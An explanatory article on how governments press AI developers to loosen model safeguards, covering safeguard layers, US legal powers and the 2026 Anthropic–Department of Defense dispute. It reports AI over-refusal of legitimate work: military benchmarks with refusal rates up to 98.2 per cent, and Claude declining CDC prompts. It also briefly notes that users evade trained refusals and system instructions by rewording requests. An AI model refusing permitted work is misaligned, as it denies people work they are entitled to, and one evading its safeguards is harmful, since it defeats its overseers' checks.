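# Government pressure to expand AI systems beyond their developers' safeguards, and how developers can keep control of modifications

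## What are an AI model's safeguards, and who can change them?

A company builds an AI model and sets limits on what the model will do and what customers may use it for. If a government agency that uses the model wants something those limits rule out, someone has to decide who may change the system.

A safeguard is anything that restricts what an AI system does or may be used for, whether the developer trains it into the model, adds it around the model or writes it into a contract. In early 2026, such limits became the subject of a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. Two federal courts have since disagreed over the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the rulings.

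A large language model consists of a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input text into output text. The developer first pretrains the model by adjusting the weights until it predicts enormous quantities of text well, and the model gains most of its knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behaviour. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run and fine-tune the model, but a customer who only sends requests over a network needs the holder's help to do either.

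### The layers of safeguard

The earliest safeguard is choosing what goes into the training data. A developer that leaves out texts on making pathogens more dangerous, for instance, gets a model that largely lacks that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, trained from scratch. The researchers removed documents containing two or more terms from a keyword list, though in one version a small program first picked out the harmless ones to keep. The keyword list alone removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing biology, whereas earlier methods had failed within several hundred.

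Filtering does not help when the request supplies the missing facts, since the filtered models used those facts when given a document that contained them. Filtering also seems to do little about tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect do not depend on precise knowledge as scientific facts do. That limits its use in arguments about surveillance, because summarising somebody's messages takes no rare knowledge. A developer would have to pretrain the model again to undo the filtering properly. The same researchers raise the option of leaving the model as it is and giving trusted customers a database of the missing material. Someone with the weights could try to train the model on the missing subject, but good text may be hard to get, since the biology documents and tests in these experiments came from a project that cost over $200,000.

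Fine-tuning produces the next layer. The developer trains the model on examples of requests to refuse, and the model learns to refuse similar ones. People get round this by rewording or disguising their requests so that they don't resemble the examples. The model also refuses some legitimate requests. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Outright refusal rates were as high as 98.2 per cent, and questions about violence, terrorism and military technology were especially likely to trigger refusals.

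*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another military benchmark, reports much lower refusal rates. Qwen 3 Next 80B declined 1.7 per cent of the questions and Claude 4.5 Haiku 1.1 per cent, although the few refusals tended to be on high-stakes matters such as when troops may engage and how they must handle detainees. The rates probably differ because the veterans' set was designed to measure refusals. The 98.2 per cent is also a maximum, so an agency can't use either benchmark's figures to predict how often a model will refuse its own analysts.

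Changing what a model refuses generally means changing its weights, which only someone who holds them can do. Anthropic has done this for Claude Gov, the models it makes for US national-security customers. According to its announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

System instructions are much easier to alter because they are ordinary text. Whoever builds an application places them ahead of the user's messages. For example, the developer might instruct the model to act as a logistics assistant, answer only from the attached manuals, and not discuss casualties. The model processes these instructions together with the user's request, and the user often never sees them. They are an easy way to keep a model on its task, but a determined user can sometimes get the model to ignore them. They can loosen a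 refusal learned in training only where that training allows it. On a government platform, a contractor or a member of the agency's own staff may well be able to rewrite them in minutes.

A safety classifier is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them, including answers the model itself would have given. Anthropic uses such blocks on its products in certain fields, and under its *Usage Policy* a customer who runs into one has not necessarily broken any rule. Customers doing cybersecurity or life-sciences work can apply for adjusted settings, so a developer can relax this safeguard for one customer without changing the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues judge that classifiers considerably reduce the number of successful attacks but are unlikely to stop all of them. Whoever runs the computers that host a classifier controls it, and that need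 not be the developer.

The usage policy sets the developer's contractual rules on what customers may use a model for. Its rules can depend on facts that no program could reliably determine from the text of a request, such as whether a person has agreed to be tracked. Anthropic's general policy prohibits designing weapons, and it also prohibits tracking people through their movements or communications without their consent. But a contract does not itself block any use of the model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its case against the Department, calls the policy "just a contractual limitation" and says the company has no means of enforcing it in the Department's operational systems.

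Anthropic can change its general policy on its own initiative. It announced the latest changes on 8 October 2026, effective 12 November (Marks & Clerk, *Be Nice To Claude*, 2026). It negotiates terms with government customers and reserves the right to tailor them where it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

A developer finds out about breaches by monitoring use. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer it suspects, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Monitoring for signs of misuse across many requests also catches what a filter on single exchanges misses, because an attacker can split an operation into pieces that each look harmless. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* describes a system that does this, which Anthropic opened to business customers in November 2026. The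 customer stores the transcripts, its security team reviews the suspicious ones and reports back, and Anthropic receives only data about the monitoring.

That arrangement suits a bank worried about a rogue AI agent on its own systems. It is a weaker check when the customer's own conduct is in question, because the customer would be reviewing itself. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a study of six AI systems used for policing, surveillance and similar purposes, uses the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability processes that lack meaningful enforcement. A government agency's review of its own conduct could easily become one.

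### Four kinds of request

A government that asks a developer to "drop the guardrails" could mean any of four things, and they have very different consequences.

A government may want permission to use an unchanged model in a new way, in which case only the contract has to change. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows selected government bodies to do foreign intelligence analysis, while the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations stay in place. Before it agrees, Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what legal powers the agency has, how willing the agency is to keep talking, what protects against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives combating human trafficking and detecting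 covert influence campaigns as examples.

A government may want the developer to remove a safeguard, which means altering the model or the programs around it. For example, Claude Gov refuses less often when working with classified papers. Removing a safeguard is different from permitting a use by contract, because a model may still decline a task the contract allows, or readily do one the contract forbids.

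A government customer may want a model retrained for a new ability. For Claude Gov, for example, Anthropic also improved the models' command of languages and dialects that matter to national security and their ability to interpret cybersecurity data. A customer can ask for better language skills without wanting to weaken any limit, and a developer that treats such a request as an attack on its safeguards will misjudge the customer. A single product announcement can combine new abilities with changes to limits, as Claude Gov's did, so a reviewer has to separate the two.

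Or a government may want the right to make future changes to the model alone. A developer that grants this right has no say in whether any later version loses safeguards or gains new abilities.

Public statements often don't make clear which of these a government wants. Anthropic says that from September 2025 the Department insisted on using Claude for "all lawful uses", while the company held out for two exclusions, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By that account, the dispute was about permission. An internal Department memorandum, quoted in the brief, described the same contract terms as an attempt to gain an "operational veto" over the military, which is a complaint about control. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April 2026 that the military needed "full access" to Anthropic's models and that operational control belonged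 to the commander-in-chief and the Department. "Full access" could mean freedom to use the model as it stands or freedom to change it.

### Four forms of delivery

Who can act on any of these requests depends heavily on where the model runs.

- Hosted by the developer: the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and the customer sends requests to it over a network.
- Hosted by a partner: another company, such as a cloud provider or defence contractor, runs the model for customers under an agreement with the developer.
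- Installed on an isolated government network: a copy of the model runs inside a system that outsiders, including the developer, cannot reach without the government's permission.
- Open weights: the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter the model.

The developer's control after delivery generally weakens from the top of this list to the bottom. A single deployment can also combine these forms. According to Anthropic, Claude reached classified US defence networks through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, so that deployment is both partner-hosted and isolated. Anthropic maintains in its court brief that once Claude is running there, the company cannot see how the Department uses the model, operate any classifier or switch anything off. It can influence the model only by training it beforehand and by offering a new version, which the government tests and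 decides whether to install. The appeals court in Washington found even this influence significant, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### A refused request, layer by layer

Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a model a batch of intercepted messages, some of which describe killings, and asks for a summary. The model replies in one line that it cannot help. The analyst cannot tell from this reply which safeguard was responsible.

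Training data selection is an unlikely cause. A model that lacks knowledge tends to answer badly rather than decline, and in this case the messages contain the facts.

The most likely cause is a trained refusal. The descriptions of violence resemble requests that the model was trained to refuse. Classification markings on the messages could also trigger a refusal, since Anthropic acknowledges that standard Claude models may refuse to handle classified material. The developer can fix this by fine-tuning the model or by supplying a version that already behaves differently. The agency can fix it only if it holds the weights and has the skill and the right to retrain them.

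The refusal might instead come from the system instructions, which an engineer can check by resending the messages without them. If a contractor wrote "do not discuss graphic violence" into the instructions for a different group of users, the contractor can delete that line the same day. If the model still refuses without the instructions, the cause is something else, possibly a classifier, which often leaves its own entry in the system's logs. Whoever operates the classifier can adjust it or exempt the agency. An agency that demands a retrained model before running these checks might be asking for far more than it needs.

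The usage policy cannot have caused the refusal, but it may still forbid the task. If the messages come from a foreign militia and the agency has the exception for foreign intelligence, the contract allows the work, at least on the models the exception covers. (In March 2026, Anthropic limited the exception to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in its own risk classification.) In that case, the refusal is an error, and the developer has good reason to fix it.

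If the messages come from Americans in the United States, the same summary could breach the ban on domestic surveillance. A model that no longer refuses would probably still write it, because the text may not show where the messages came from or under what authority the agency collected them. Only monitoring could then detect the breach, and on an isolated network the people doing the monitoring work for the government.

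## What powers can a government use against a developer's limits?

When a developer refuses a government's request, the government can write its demands into procurement contracts, cancel the developer's existing contracts, bar it from supply chains, withhold licences, order it to comply, or take over the company or its model. Most of these powers only cost the developer money if it refuses, but a compulsory order or a takeover could, at least in theory, override the refusal.

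### Purchase terms

A government needs no special power to set purchase terms, because any buyer can choose what to buy. The terms bind only a developer that wants the government's business. In a January 2026 speech, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

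A government can also use its purchasing to influence a model's answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of what to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion.

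The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued the implementing memorandum in December 2025. Agencies must put the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and give users a way to report outputs that breach the principles. The order allows a vendor to show its neutrality by disclosing its system instructions or test results, discourages agencies from asking for model weights, and allows exceptions for national security systems. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the breach, the vendor may have to pay the cost of shutting the system down.

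A developer can satisfy much of this with paperwork. The larger effect might come from companies adjusting their models in advance to keep federal business, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that the techniques developers use to make models safer also work for censorship. It cites the Trump administration's pressure over diversity instructions as an example from a democracy.

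A government can also use a contract to stop a supplier from enforcing its own rules. In 2021, Israel signed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract worth about $1.2 billion, with Google and Amazon. In October 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the contract forbids the companies from restricting or suspending Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaches their terms of service. The investigation also reported that if a foreign court obtained Israeli data and barred the company from disclosing this, the company would identify the country to Israel through a coded payment. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. A developer that agrees to a term like the first one can no longer enforce its usage policy by suspending the government's access.

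Microsoft, which had a separate relationship with the Israeli military, kept the ability to cut off services and used it. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said Microsoft's own business records contained evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had not looked at the customer's content. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had already moved the data elsewhere.

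Microsoft could cut off the services because it hosted them, but it acted on what journalists had found. It could not stop the customer from taking its data to another supplier. Microsoft withdrew particular services from one unit and continued its other work for Israel.

### Cancellation and exclusion

A US government agency can generally cancel a contract for its own convenience if it pays certain costs, so it rarely needs a new legal power to do so. In February 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, removed Anthropic from its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts and from USAi.gov, a government AI platform. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, a client note from the law firm Venable, describes the removal. The immediate loss of income may have been small. Kat Duffy of the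 Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix she thought most agencies were on a plan costing one dollar per subscriber.

Exclusion from supply chains is harsher because it also affects sales to other companies. Two supply-chain statutes let agencies keep a supplier out of government systems and out of contractors' work on them, and the Department invoked these powers against Anthropic in 2026. Hegseth went further, declaring in a social media post that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Venable compares this with the ban on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. That ban also covered contractors' non-government operations, but Congress had written it into law, and the firm found no comparable procurement law clearly supporting Hegseth's prohibition.

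Cancellation and exclusion put pressure on a developer by threatening its revenue, but neither can make it retrain a model. A broad exclusion could threaten far more revenue than the government contract was worth.

### Licensing and export controls

A licence requirement lets a government stop a company from doing something until the company agrees to conditions. The main US example is export control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licences for sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. The department can block a foreign sale, but the Act does not oblige a company to supply the US government.

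In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. The rule was meant to control where weights go and set no requirements for what models should refuse.

A government can use export licences as a bargaining tool. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain sales in China in exchange for export licences. A government could in principle bargain over a developer's safeguards in a similar way, especially if the developer depended on foreign customers, though the legal basis for such a condition would be open to challenge.

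### How the Defense Production Act works

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president powers over industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the 1950 act's three current titles. Title I covers compulsory priorities and allocations, Title III offers loans, purchases and other financial incentives, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

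The government has already used the Defense Production Act on AI developers, but only to get information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required companies to report on their training activities, safety test results and model weights. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the order relied on Title VII of the Act. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, he was probably referring to Title I, which is much more coercive.

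The main power in Title I, set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require companies to perform defence contracts ahead of other work, and to accept such contracts if he finds the companies able to perform them. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

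A priority order, which the regulations call a rated order, must include a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) sets out when a supplier must accept or reject one. It would apply, for example, if an agency placed a rated order for access to a commercial AI model while the developer's computers were already running at capacity.

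1. The developer has 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary rated order in writing, and 10 for one with the highest rating. In certain emergencies the order can demand an answer within 6 or 12 hours.
2. The developer generally has to accept. It cannot charge the agency more, or impose different terms, than it would for a comparable ordinary order.
3. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, it has to offer the earliest date it can meet. Being busy with ordinary customers is no excuse.
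4. It then schedules the work ahead of ordinary orders where necessary, which here could mean slower service for commercial customers.

A priority order gives the agency the same product as everyone else, only sooner. Rozenshtein describes these orders as well established and regularly used in defence procurement, including for software. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but has otherwise barely used it since the 1950s.

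The statute requires the president to make an additional finding that a material is scarce and essential before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition on all of Title I, but the U.S. Code requires it only for that kind of control. An order directing one developer to serve the military would probably not need it.

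Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that Congress included defence production among the authorities it extended in a stopgap law that month. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) explains that authority under the stopgap law lasts until 11 December 2026 at the latest. The Act may therefore soon face another deadline.

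Recent uses of the Act have mostly been less coercive than Title I. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to let arms manufacturers make voluntary agreements on munitions (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). In October he invoked it to offer incentives for oil production (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

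### Can the Act compel a retrained model?

The Act's text does not settle whether the government can order a product that a company has never sold. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, asks both whether the Act covers new products and whether a particular demand is for a new product or just for an existing one on different terms.

The milder demand is for Claude with the usage restrictions removed from the contract. The government can argue that this is the same product because the model's weights and abilities do not change. Anthropic can argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody. The regulations give Anthropic some support, since a supplier may reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. But Anthropic already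 adjusts its terms for selected government customers, which makes it harder to say what its regular terms for an agency are.

The government could avoid some of this by using the allocation power, whose wording about conditions is broad. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government.

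An order to retrain the model looks much more like an order for a new product. James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe they can compel companies to make things they don't ordinarily supply. Baker disagrees, arguing that if Congress had wanted to grant that power, it should have said so clearly. His view is supported by the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous text. The Supreme Court recently relied on the doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

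The regulations also help the developer by letting a supplier reject an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed", again unless Commerce directs otherwise. The parallel rule for the farm sector in the Code of Federal Regulations allows refusal only where a service is "not capable of being performed". On the plain wording, Commerce's rule depends on what the company does, while the farm rule depends on what it could do. A developer could certainly retrain its model, so it has a stronger case for refusing under Commerce's rule.

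The government also has textual arguments. The statute applies to companies "capable" of performing a contract and doesn't mention whether they have done similar work before. The Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, which could cover retraining. A government lawyer could also point to Claude Gov, which the law firm Jones Walker describes as fine-tuned for national security, and argue that Anthropic already retrains models for this customer and that the order just requires more of the same. Anthropic could reply that it has never sold a version without the limits in dispute.

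Developers sometimes keep models with little or no refusal training for internal testing. An order for one of these models would not require any retraining, so the argument about new products would be much weaker. But the regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A developer that has never sold its test model could rely on that exception, at least until Commerce overrode it.

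A retraining order might also violate the First Amendment. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, forcing a company to remove its limits might compel it to express views it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

On these arguments, the government has a respectable case for removing contract terms and a much weaker one for compelling retraining. No court has decided either point. Even a valid order might not produce a good model, because the priority power excludes "contracts of employment". The government could order the company to do the work, but the statute gives the government no obvious way to stop the engineers from resigning.

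A company that ignores an order while challenging it risks criminal penalties under the Act. Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. The threat of an order alone may be enough to make a company give way. In Anthropic's case, Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the same week and turned to the supply-chain designation instead.

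Congress may narrow the power. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service noted in August that the Senate had no companion bill. The restriction might be modest, since the president decides when to declare a national emergency. The bill also wouldn't settle whether the government can order a company to make a new product.

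### Apple and orders to change a product

In the closest US precedent on compelled changes to software, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple in February 2016 to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the December 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone's software could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed delays between guesses. The order required Apple to write software that would disable these protections so that the FBI could try every passcode.

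The order rested on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. Apple objected that the government was making it build a tool to defeat its own security. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten staff two to four weeks, so the dispute was more about whether a court could order the work than about how much work it was.

Apple never got a final ruling. On 21 March 2016, a day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it said it had accessed the data, and it withdrew its request. In a separate case about a drug dealer's iPhone, a magistrate judge in New York had ruled for Apple in February. He concluded that the government wanted the court to grant "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The government later dropped that case too, after someone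 provided the passcode.

The New York ruling gives a developer limited help against the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein points out that the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel, so a court could agree with the New York judge and still enforce a priority order. Still, the cases show that judges may hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

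British law explicitly allows ministers to require a communications company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. They do this by issuing a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and the company generally can't reveal that it has received one. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups belonging to users anywhere in the world. Apple cannot read backups that use its Advanced Data Protection feature, because only the user holds the keys.

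Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain later that month and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance complaints. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order in September, limited to British users' backups. As of October, new British users still couldn't switch the feature on.

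Apple avoided changing its design by withdrawing the feature, but British users lost the protection it provided. An AI developer could withdraw a model from a country in response to a similar order, but this would be much harder if the order came from its home government.

### Taking over a company or its weights

A government that seized a model's weights could retrain the model without the developer's agreement. The US has not seized an AI developer's weights, and the president has no clear general power to do so. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that authority.

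Title II of the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property until Congress let it lapse in 1953. A provision of the Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory military orders. Congress wrote the provision for factories that produce articles and materials, and applying it to model weights would be new. The Fifth Amendment would also require the government to pay compensation for any lawful taking of property.

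A government can also gain influence by buying shares in a developer. In August 2025 the US took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. The House bill would limit the use of the Defense Production Act for such investments, according to the Congressional Research Service. A minority stake would not by itself let a government order retraining, though a controlling one might.

A seized copy would also become outdated. The government would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power to retrain it well, and it would have no claim on the developer's next model unless it also took over the company.

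### Where the state can direct companies

In China the government can set a model's limits before release, so it has less need to fight a developer over them afterwards. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens state authority or national unity. Ball and Hackemann relay reports that the internet regulator makes companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts reportedly concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

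These rules show how directly a state can specify a model's behaviour. They mostly add refusals, though, whereas the Department wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese developer can still negotiate informally or delay, but it has little chance of defeating a security agency's demand in an independent court.

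## What happened between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense?

In February 2026 the Department threatened Anthropic with two of these powers, the Defense Production Act and a supply-chain risk designation, and it imposed the designation within days. The Department had used Claude under Anthropic's limits for more than a year before the dispute.

### Before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out a history that both sides largely accepted. The Department of Defense began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, who had agreed to a usage policy that allowed more than the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain kinds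 of intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic describes these terms as a government-specific addendum to its ordinary policy.

The Department kept approving and buying the product with these limits in place. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into work across the Department. The clearance is weak evidence that officers were happy with the contract terms, because a clearance mainly shows that a company can protect secrets. But Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, nobody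 at the Department objected to the limits at the time.

The Department also came to depend on Claude. In March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Department's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. That may help explain why the Department spent months trying to change Anthropic's terms instead of switching suppliers.

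### The demand for "all lawful uses"

By Anthropic's account, the disagreement began in September 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the Department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

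Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On 9 January, Hegseth made the demand general policy by issuing an AI strategy for the Department that required an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The requirement appeared under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism". The Department now officially wanted models free of developers' usage restrictions, which on paper left Michael little room to make exceptions for Anthropic.

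Also in January, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. In *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul cites an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the operation. It is unclear what Claude did. Helping to plan a raid, or sorting intelligence for one, would not in itself have breached either of the two limits.

### Why Anthropic kept two limits

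Amodei told the Department that Claude was not safe for either use, for different reasons. He argued that Claude could not conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could kill American service members or civilians. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Department's expertise in running operations.

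His objection to mass surveillance was also partly about reliability, since Claude might gather more information about Americans than the user had intended. But he mainly argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which he wrote "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could turn them into a profile of each person without anyone breaking a rule written for human readers.

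If a later model proved accurate enough, the reliability argument would no longer apply, and Anthropic would have to find another reason to keep its limit on autonomous weapons or give the limit up. A better model would strengthen the argument about surveillance. That argument also conflicted directly with the Department's wording, because Anthropic was worried about surveillance that might well be lawful, and a promise to stay within the law could not have satisfied it.

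Anthropic also argued that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values" and undermine its founders' purpose in starting the company.

According to CBS News, the Department replied that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited. If so, the two limits would rarely have stopped anything the Department meant to do, and the practical question was who would decide in doubtful cases.

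### The Department's complaints

One complaint was that Claude had refused legitimate work. Government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic said it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it found out, and the judge saw no sign that the CDC blamed the company or disliked the solution. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court in Washington nevertheless counted such refusals against Anthropic.

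The incident shows that training meant for the general public can obstruct a government agency with a legitimate reason to ask. It is poor evidence of how Claude Gov handles military work. But a unit in combat may not be able to wait for its supplier to sort out a refusal the way a health agency usually can, so the Department could find this worrying without suspecting bad intentions.

In a Department memorandum dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought its limits had been crossed. He described Claude as a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and wrote that it could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

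Anthropic gave evidence that it has no access to a model the Department is running and that a deployed model does not change by itself. The government offered nothing to contradict this and stopped defending its claim to the contrary. It argued instead that a new version of Claude might arrive with changes that are hard to detect. The Department tests each new version itself, which reduces that risk, but testers can only try a sample of the situations a model will meet, so the concern has some merit. It applies equally to every other company's models, though. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals, and the only difference it could point to was that it did not trust Anthropic.

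Contract terms create a different uncertainty, which testing the model can't remove. Suppose dozens of drones are attacking a ship, too many for the crew to approve each shot. Before using Claude, the commander would have to work out whether this counted as lethal autonomous warfare under the contract, and the answer might depend on how a lawyer read a few words.

Officials objected most strongly to what they called a veto. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denies wanting an approval role in the Department's operational decisions, and the judge found no evidence that it had sought anything beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could describe the same offer to consider exceptions. Anthropic would have seen the offer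 as making its limits more flexible, while the Department saw that an officer might have to call the company for permission in the middle of an operation.

As another example, Michael wrote that during active military operations, Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the contract plainly allowed. He later explained that he meant a remark by an Anthropic executive to one of the Department's software suppliers. The district court named neither the executive nor the operation, so it is unclear whether this was the Venezuela raid. It is also unclear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that it should. Michael cited no attempt to stop this use of Claude, and Amodei assured the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

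In a television interview on 20 November 2026, Michael gave a broader list of Anthropic's restrictions. He said the company told the Department it could not use Claude for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces CNBC's coverage. He said many of the Department's suppliers build weapons, so a product they could not use for that purpose was a supply chain risk. Neither restriction is among the two Anthropic says it insisted on. The company's general policy does ban weapons design, so Michael may have meant that policy or been reading the ban on autonomous warfare broadly.

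### From the ultimatum to the designation

By February both sides were arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, including by democracies, and he discussed the subject again in a *New York Times* interview on 12 February. Senior officials criticised the company, and newspapers printed details of the talks from unnamed sources. Amodei and Michael both complained about the publicity in their emails.

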